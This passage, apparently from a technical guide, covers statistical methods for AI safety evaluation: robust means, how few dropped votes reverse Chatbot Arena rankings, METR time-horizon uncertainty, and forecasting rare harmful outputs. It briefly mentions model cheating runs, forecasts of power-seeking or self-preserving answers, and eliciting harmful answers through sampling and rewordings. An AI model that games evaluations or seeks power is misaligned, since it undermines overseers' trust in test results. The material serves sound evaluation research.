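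The trimmed mean can have a similar guarantee if the amount of trimming is right. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that uses the first half of the data to set an upper and a lower cut-off, then replaces any value in the second half that lies beyond a cut-off with that cut-off. At 95% confidence, about 27 records in the first half lie beyond each cut-off regardless of sample size, so the affected share shrinks as the sample grows. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) derives comparable bounds for the classical trimmed mean. Trimming a constant 1% from each end of skewed data has no such guarantee, because the result approaches the average of the middle 98% rather than the full average.

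Robust estimators are also less precise than the mean when the data are clean. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result that, under mild conditions, median-of-means has π/2 times the variance of the sample mean in large samples, so it needs about 57% more records for the same precision.

When harm is rare, the median-of-means guarantee can hold but be too loose to be useful. In the earlier example, one output costs 10,000 dollars and the other 999 cost one dollar each, so the true average is about 11 dollars. With 500 records in 25 blocks of 20, median-of-means almost always gives one dollar, because few blocks contain a costly case. The guarantee still holds because the standard deviation is 316 dollars, which only limits the error to 141 dollars. Trimming can also hide rare failures. If a model fails on 10 of 500 prompts, trimming 2% of the results from each end removes every failure and gives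 a failure rate of zero.

### Repair or concealment

In the severity example, all three robust estimators give 1. This is an improvement only if the five high scores are errors. If a faulty logger wrote 100 instead of 1, the plain mean overstates the true average of 1 by half, and trimming corrects the error. If the five outputs really caused severe harm, the plain mean is right, and trimming hides the outputs the evaluator most needed to find.

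The 1,000 numbers are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as the original outputs, the logs or a second scoring.

The cost of removing real records for being extreme follows from a short calculation. If X is the severity of a genuine output and c is the cut-off, then:

E[X] − E[X | X ≤ c] = P(X > c) × (E[X | X > c] − E[X | X ≤ c])

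The right-hand side is positive whenever genuine outputs score above the cut-off, so removing high scores then understates average harm. Here the shortfall is 0.005 × 99 = 0.495. Removing records because of a documented fault doesn't cause this bias if the fault is unrelated to the output's severity. Evaluators should therefore remove records only for a documented fault, never just because their scores are extreme.

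The evaluator must also handle every record with the same fault in the same way. Someone who checks only the high scores for logging errors will correct the errors that exaggerate harm and miss those that hide it. Checking a random sample of ordinary records, or every record from the faulty logger, avoids this. Deleting the affected records also understates harm if the fault is more common among severe outputs, for instance because a scoring program crashes on long, detailed harmful answers. In that case, the evaluator should score the records again instead.

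Readers may disagree about a cause, so the evaluator should report the result both with and without the disputed records. If two of the five high scores turn out to be logging errors, the evaluator would report an average of 1.495 for all 1,000 records and 1.298 for the other 998.

METR followed a similar practice in version 1.1 of its task suite. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, gave general reasons for the changes, and published the old and new time horizons side by side. But even when the cause of a record is known, it can still be unclear how to treat it, as METR found with the cheating runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

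### How few records would reverse the conclusion

The decisive records are easy to spot in a severity average but may look ordinary in a regression or a ranking. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, propose asking how small a share of the records an analyst would have to drop to reverse the conclusion. Trying every combination is impractical because a sample of 400 records has over a billion subsets of four, which would take more than 33 years to check at one second per analysis.

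Their method replaces the search with an approximation:

1. Give every record a weight of 1 and run the analysis once.
2. Calculate each record's influence score, which is the rate at which the result changes as that record's weight changes.
3. Sort the scores and add up those that push hardest towards the current conclusion, until their total is large enough to reverse it.
4. Drop those records and run the analysis again.

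If the conclusion changes in the last step, the analyst can be certain that a few records decide the result. A negative finding is less certain, because the approximation may have missed a smaller or better-chosen set of records that would change the conclusion.

Broderick and colleagues applied the check to published economics studies. In a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one household changed the estimate to +0.4 and cut the standard error to 3.19. The sign change alone is unremarkable, because the original estimate was compatible with zero. But dropping 15 households gave a statistically significant increase in profit of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

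Results with small standard errors can be fragile too. In a study of Oregon's public health insurance lottery, most of the estimated health benefits had p-values well below 0.01. Removing about 0.5% of respondents reversed the sign of most of them. For one outcome, removing 10 of roughly 22,000 people made the effect non-significant.

Standard errors don't show whether a few records decide a result, because they shrink as the sample grows, while the effect of dropping a fixed share of records does not. Let Δ be the distance from the estimate to zero and σ/√N the estimate's standard error. The estimate is significant at the 5% level if Δ is greater than 1.96σ/√N. Dropping a share α of the records can move the estimate by about σT, where T depends mostly on α and somewhat on the shape of the influence scores. For α = 1% and normally distributed scores, T is 0.0266. With more than about 5,400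 records, 1.96/√N is smaller than T, so a result can be significant and still change sign when the analyst drops the right 1% of records.

In small samples, a lead that isn't statistically significant can still take more than a few dropped records to reverse. In the comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 harmless prompts, o1's lead wasn't significant, but reversing it requires dropping 11 of the 500 records, or 2.2%, because each record is either a success or a failure and none has much influence.

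Removing outliers doesn't necessarily make a result less sensitive to a few records. Broderick and colleagues re-examined a study of cash transfers in Mexico in which the researchers had already trimmed the highest spending figures for households that weren't poor enough to qualify. The results for those households were still much more sensitive than the results for poor households. Even when a model fits perfectly and the data has no outliers, a result can fail the check if the effect is small compared with the variation in the data.

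One objection is that the check chooses records after seeing how they affect the result. Any finite sample has a most influential 1%, and dropping it will always shift the result. Broderick and colleagues treat a failed check as a warning that the result may not hold in a slightly different population, and they don't recommend discarding the result.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, address the objection more directly by testing whether a set's influence is greater than ordinary sampling would produce. They set the suspect records aside, split the rest into blocks and find the most influential set in each. They then fit an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest value in a sample, to the influence of those sets and calculate how often it would produce influence as great as the suspect set's. Their theory covers least-squares regression, so it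 doesn't directly apply to the logistic models used to rank AI models and estimate time horizons.

They also warn that influence scores underestimate the effect of sets of records and of highly influential single records. In the severity example, the scores of the five records add up to 0.4925, but dropping all five lowers the average by 0.495. The gap can be much larger in complicated models, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) documents failures in natural data even when the share to drop is very small. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since the method in *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) handles millions of records on a single processor thread. The paper suggests using it to detect contamination and duplicates.

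### Model rankings that depend on two votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users submit a prompt, read the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a score θ_i and assumes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted the drop-a-few-records check to this model and applied it to past votes from Chatbot Arena, several related sites and MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions. The table shows how many votes they had to drop to change the top-ranked model. The true minimum may be lower because the search is approximate.

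| Ranking | Who voted | Votes dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

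Two votes on Chatbot Arena decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked higher. Both were losses by the earlier version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it above the later version, which OpenAI had released less than three months after it. The two versions were practically tied, so the change in order is better evidence that the site shouldn't have ranked one above the other than that its data are poor. Huang and colleagues confirm that how easily removing votes changes a ranking depends on the gap between the models' scores.

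This also complicates their explanation that MT-bench is stable because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. MT-bench covers only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies. A wider gap between the top two could explain much of the difference in stability.

Reporting confidence intervals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Chatbot Arena's operators also publish a ranking that uses bootstrap intervals, in which models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Huang and colleagues found arenas where this method ranked one model alone in first place, but that model was no longer the sole leader after they dropped a small share of the votes.

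A strong language model rated the two decisive votes as atypical of what users would prefer. Under the rule above, that rating doesn't justify deleting them. The users may have preferred the weaker models' answers, and a site that removed surprising votes would be measuring agreement with its own expectations.

Random contamination has milder effects than worst-case removal because random errors partly cancel, while worst-case removals all push in the same direction. Huang and colleagues cite work by Zhao and co-authors in which replacing 10% of votes with coin flips moved two models by up to five places. That share of votes is thousands of times larger than the share whose removal swapped the top two models.

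### METR's time horizon

A few tasks can decide a model's time horizon on METR's measure in the same way. Critics of the original suite counted only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, although most frontier progress in 2025 fell in that range. One or two extra successes there could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, where the critics counted just six. The critics also noted that the task topics were public, so developers could train for them, perhaps without intending to.

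One of the original METR paper's main authors accepts much of this criticism. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He agrees that the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. He defends the paper by saying it was meant to estimate the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. Because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, errors in a few of them hardly change the slope of that trend. Other METR staff have replied that different curve shapes produce the same exponential trend.

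This defence is convincing for the long-run trend but much less so for a single model or a recent change of pace. In version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and revised and removed others. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a small part to new testing software.

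Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak reassurance. METR points out that the intervals describe how results would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. The added tasks did improve precision, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

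Modelling choices also affect the result. Until March 2026, METR's software penalized steep curves too strongly, through a technique known as regularization, which made the fitted curves too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the available tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the end of the suite, where data are scarce. If the curve is too flat there, it crosses 50% too late. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

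Failures on easy tasks can have a similar effect. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would be strictly better. Because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, an occasional failure there flattens the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

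METR tried several alternatives that are less sensitive to such failures. To compare them, it left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model gave the best predictions. It also gives Opus 4.6 a shorter 50% horizon than the standard method does. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

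METR nevertheless considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, because the confidence intervals from resampling the tasks often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Its recalculation of the horizons using only private tasks, which developers can't have seen, supports this. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. The recalculation can't rule out that developers trained on similar tasks, which was part of the critics' concern.

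The ranking is right about the size of the errors, but the modelling errors don't cancel out, because most of METR's alternative analyses lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Errors in the human times probably inflate the horizons too, because the tasks that look longest tend to be those whose length someone has overestimated. METR's rough correction for these errors, which it describes as very uncertain, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite. On private tasks alone, it gives 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure.

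## Estimating rare and severe harm from heavy-tailed data

Suppose each output of a model causes 1,000 units of harm with probability 0.001 and otherwise none, so the average harm is 1. About 61% of samples of 500 outputs contain no harm, and they give an estimated average of 0 with a standard error of 0. Another 30% contain one harmful output and give an estimate of 2, and the rest give 4 or more. No sample of this size can give the correct average, and most make the model look harmless.

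The standard deviation of harm in this example is about 32, so it takes roughly 100,000 outputs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the average. A smaller test without failures can put an upper limit on average harm only if there is also a known limit on how bad a single case can be. After 0 harmful outputs in 500, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%, so if no case can exceed 1,000, the upper limit on average harm is about 6.

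### Describing a tail

Tail value-at-risk (TVaR) is the average score among the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. In the example, the worst tenth of outputs averages 10, because it contains all the harm. TVaR is a better measure than the mean of how severe the bad cases are, but an estimate from a sample includes only the cases in that sample, so TVaR is 0 in the 61% of samples without a harmful output.

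To estimate the probability of cases worse than any in the sample, an analyst has to assume a shape for the tail. The usual method is to pick a high threshold and keep only the exceedances, the amounts by which scores above the threshold exceed it. Under broad conditions, their distribution approaches the generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

P(exceedance > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

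Here σ sets the scale, and ξ, the tail index, sets how slowly the probability of extreme values falls. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. The table shows the effect of ξ when σ = 1.

| Tail index ξ | Share of exceedances above 10 | Average exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | None (the maximum is 2) | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 36 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 11 | Infinite |

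From ξ = 0.5 upwards the variance is infinite, so neither ordinary standard errors nor the median-of-means guarantee applies.

Two models can have the same TVaR and very different tails. For example, a model with σ = 1 and ξ = 0 and a model with σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.5 both have an average exceedance of 1, so they have the same TVaR if their thresholds are equal. But 1 in 22,000 of the first model's exceedances is above 10, compared with 1 in 121 of the second's. This is the main reason to estimate the tail index as well as TVaR.

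If the threshold is too low, the generalized Pareto formula fits badly, but if it is too high, few exceedances remain.

### Extrapolating from a test to deployment

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will answer billions. A prompt that drew a refusal in the test may still have a small probability of drawing a harmful output, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment:

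1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, is roughly the level that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
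5. Extend the line to one prompt in n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 2 in a billion for the worst prompt in 100, and 1 in 22,000 for the worst in 1,000. Between these points, −log p halves from 20 to 10. Because the line is straight, −log p halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is 0.7% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 8% for the worst in 100,000. None of the 1,000 test prompts would have seemed dangerous to someone who sampled a few answers to each.

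The same line can also be used to forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, and the probability of at least one harmful output when each of n prompts gets one answer. The latter can be high even if no single prompt is likely to elicit harm. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

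Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. The maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution, and the line is right for one of them, the Gumbel family, which corresponds to a tail index of 0 for the scores ψ. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this family by analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used. Drawing more prompts in search of the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. Trusting the line requires the experimental evidence, because the analogy is only a reason to try it.

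For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts seeking information about it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with results on far larger sets. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before chat and safety training. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

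| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes too far off to be useful. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The straight line gave an underestimate, the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

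A smaller experiment, closer to what evaluators care about, sampled 100 to 500 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst test prompt would remain the worst. When no test prompt produced the information in at least half of its answers but a later prompt did, the forecast exceeded 50% three times in four.

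They also wrote 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast how likely the model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of those prompts. The average error was only 0.06 orders of magnitude, but it rose to 0.19 when no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one. They acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect behaviour in open-ended use.

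All these results assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. The deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, and the forecasts have no confidence intervals. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of prompts needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which seems too optimistic. The ten highest of 1,000 scores span one order of magnitude in rarity, from one in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for 100,000 prompts extends the fitted line by two more orders of magnitude, and a forecast for a billion extends it by six.

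A slope estimated from ten scores is also imprecise. Its standard error is about a third of its value, even if the tail is exactly exponential and the analyst uses the most efficient method. In the worked example, an error of that size would change the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 from 8% to about 2% or 21%.

### Why the line can miss the worst prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error into parts with different causes:

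forecast score − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise distribution differs between models only in scale. On average, the top test scores are slightly more extreme than their assigned rarity implies, so a line through ten of them tends to rise too fast and make the forecast too high. This fits the misuse experiment, where only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates.

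Curvature makes the forecast too low when the tail is heavier than exponential, because scores keep growing faster than the line, and too high when the tail is lighter.

The last term applies when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacked. If one prompt in 5,000 uses an especially effective trick, a test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. When the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low. A better formula can't fix this if the scores on ordinary prompts contain no information about the rare kind.

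Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, an extrapolation of less than one order of magnitude. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

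The contrast with the earlier results probably comes partly from the prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts about a substance from a single set of instructions, so the prompts were likely to resemble one another. Real users write more varied prompts, which are more likely to include rare kinds that a test misses. The behaviour and the models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the prompts.

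Because the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. At each step they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This training could also make a model predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore apply an adjustment only if it would lower the risk score it acts on.

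In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so a typical error became roughly eight times smaller. Training the model directly to reduce the risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to improve performance.

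The password result is less useful than it sounds because the training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, to a level where the forecast's accuracy hardly matters. A version of the training that changed the model much less cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, which roughly halves a typical error.

Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training, including 170 where the leak came after the first token, and in none after training. They haven't tested the method on models above 8 billion parameters, and the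 training needs large sets of scored prompts. Someone judging a finished model can't use the training but can still use their account of the errors.

### Measuring rare outputs for a single prompt

Every forecast of this kind starts from elicitation probabilities, and small ones take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of samples also affected which models looked safer.

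Some of that rise may come from errors by the automated judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is fallible, and repeated sampling gives it more chances to flag a harmless answer.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt, they use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then weight each answer to undo the alteration:

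estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(x_i) is 1 if the judge labels answer x_i harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model produces x_i with probability p(x_i), and the altered copy produces it with probability q(x_i).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, and the altered copy once in five. Direct sampling of 500 answers would find no harmful answers 95% of the time. The altered copy would give about 100 in 500. In the ideal case, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

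In practice the weights vary a lot, and the saving is much smaller. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights dominate the estimate. If the copy never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can produce, the estimate will be too low and the sample will contain no sign of the error. Angell and colleagues reduce both problems by keeping the copy close to the original, and they use a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings that give the most precise estimates. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

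This check covers only probabilities that direct sampling can measure. With 10,000 answers, an observed rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000, and a true rate far below 1 in 10,000 usually produces no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues report a probability of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, which is too small to confirm in practice by direct sampling.

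A precise estimate for one wording of a request may also have little practical value, because the probability of a harmful answer can change greatly with the wording. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, because it favours estimates that are too high by chance, but new samples confirmed that the effect is large. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

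To predict risk on new prompts, Angell and colleagues use the distribution of their estimates directly. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The test set was a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and the deployment set was the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This task was easier than the forecasts above because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random division put rewordings of nearly every request in both. The formula also gives no chance of exceeding the highest test value, so it can't predict anything worse than the test found.

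Importance sampling estimates are therefore most useful as an input to a forecast, where they can replace the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators of commercial models don't have, and Angell and colleagues haven't tried it on reasoning models or long conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. The danger is small for text that nobody will act on, but greater for an agent with access to real systems.

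### Estimating the tail index

The straight-line forecast assumes a tail index instead of estimating it. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asks whether an estimated tail index can distinguish models with the same mean and TVaR. Zhou ran four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for a model to continue. The Detoxify classifier then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

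Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five conditions, or gates, that a pair of models must meet before a difference in tail index counts.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Similar means | The 95% interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 |
| 2. Similar TVaR | The 95% interval for the difference in TVaR (worst tenth) lies within ±0.20 |
| 3. Enough data | Each model has at least 500 exceedances |
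| 4. Good fit | A goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level |
| 5. Stability | Moving the threshold up or down by two percentiles changes each ξ by less than 0.05 |

The first two gates require evidence that the models are similar. A non-significant difference isn't enough, since the test may lack power. A pair that passes all five gates must also have non-overlapping intervals for ξ and estimates that differ by more than 0.10.

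Zhou found three apparent effects that fail these rules. The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou added random noise to one model's internal representation of the input. The estimated tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The generalized Pareto distribution had fitted the pilot data well, so the goodness-of-fit test did not reveal the problem.

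The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition. For two models with a similar tail index ξ, the number of exceedances each one needs to detect a difference Δξ is:

n ≥ 2(z_(α/2) + z_β)²(1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If ξ is near 0, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 exceedances per model. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, only one prompt in 20 gives an exceedance, so each model needs about 31,400 prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 125,600. These are minimums because Zhou's full set of rules is stricter than the test behind the formula and had less power on artificial data.

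Under the same theory, the pilot difference has a standard error of about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference itself. The two 95% intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, also overlapped widely. Ordinary intervals would have given an analyst enough warning without the gate.

The second false result came from the scale of the scores. In the full runs, the tail indices were between 0.91 and 1.21. Probabilities can't have tails this heavy, because a positive index implies that scores have no upper limit, and an index above 1 implies an infinite mean. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the distribution for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold to the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo fell from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its highest scores clustered just below 1.

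Zhou then applied the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the upper limit by stretching the scale near 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.999 becomes 6.9. After the transform, the distribution fitted all four models at the 99th percentile, with tail indices between −0.18 and 0.00.

Zhou describes these light tails as the true ones and attributes the heavy ones to the cap at 1. Crowding below the cap explains an estimate near −1, but the high estimates at the lower threshold more likely arise because most scores are tiny and a few are hundreds of times larger. The tail index also depends on the scale. If the logit scores have an exponential tail, the odds s/(1 − s) have a heavy one, even though both rank the outputs identically.

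Neither scale measures harm. Detoxify gave scores within 0.003 of each other to three of Mistral-Nemo's outputs: a fictional threat of violence, a rant about a football club and a quoted argument. A light tail in a classifier's confidence is therefore not evidence that the harm from a model's outputs has a light tail.

The third false result appeared only at the 97th percentile, one of five thresholds from the 95th to the 99th at which Zhou compared every pair of models on the logit scale. There, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates, and their tail indices differed by 0.139 with intervals that didn't overlap. No pair passed at the other four thresholds. Across a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.168, which is larger than the apparent difference between the models. The stability gate rejects the pair, though by a narrower margin than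 Zhou suggests. Qwen's index was 0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th, well within the allowed change of 0.05, so for Qwen the rejection must come from the change between the 95th and the 97th.

Zhou's final comparison uses the 99th percentile, and none of the six pairs shows a difference in tail index that meets all the conditions. Five pairs fail because their means or TVaRs aren't similar enough. The remaining pair, again Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, differs by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the intervals overlap. Zhou therefore claims only that this pair showed no sufficiently large effect.

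Even that is weak evidence of no difference. Zhou had planned to use the 95th percentile of the raw scores, but chose the logit scale and the 99th percentile after seeing the data. At that threshold, 30,000 prompts give about 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 required by the third gate. By the formula above, a sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The stability gate also can't be fully applied at the 99th percentile, because there is no percentile two points higher to compare it with. However, Zhou reports that no pair passes at any of the five thresholds once the stability gate is applied, so the choice of threshold didn't cause the negative result.

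The study covers one dataset, and no genuine difference between real models has yet passed the rules. Zhou also rescored the outputs by how improbable their wording was under a language model, a score with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit these scores for any model, apparently because the highest ones came from a mixture of odd outputs such as stray computer code. The study is much stronger evidence that tail indices are easy to get wrong than that they are useless. For toxicity scores like those in the study, TVaR is safer because it doesn't require fitting a distribution to the tail.

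### An extrapolated estimate or an upper limit

The straight-line forecast assumes that the scores ψ have a tail index of 0. In the worked example, it gave 8% for the worst prompt in 100,000. If the line were otherwise right at one prompt in 100, the correct figure would be 37% with a tail index of 0.1 and 1.2% with an index of −0.1. By the same reasoning as in Zhou's formula, distinguishing an index of 0.1 from 0 in a single model takes about 780 exceedances, but the forecast uses ten.

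The alternative to extrapolation is an upper limit on the failure rate, which can be too loose to guide a decision. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper limit is 0.3%, which allows up to 300,000 failures in 100 million similar prompts. The true number could be 100,000 or zero. Searching for the worst prompt can show that a failure exists, but as Jones and colleagues point out, the search may find failures too rare to occur in use and miss others. When failures are too rare to appear in any feasible test, extrapolation is the only way to estimate their rate, but the evaluator has no data from that part of the distribution to check the estimate.

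Evaluators can partly check a forecast by repeating it on a smaller scale. With 10,000 test prompts, they can forecast the worst score among them from random subsets of 100 and publish the typical error next to the real forecast. They can also repeat the fit with the 10, 20 and 50 highest scores to see how much the forecast depends on the number of scores used. Neither check can detect that a kind of prompt is missing from all 10,000, and that omission makes the forecast too low. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe, although a high one is a good reason to delay the release or add safeguards.

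## Carrying a test result over to different conditions of use

One form of distribution shift occurs when real use includes a kind of prompt that the test did not. Other forms can distort a forecast just as badly, and they affect ordinary failure rates as well as extreme ones. How far a test result still applies depends on which part of the data-generating process has changed.

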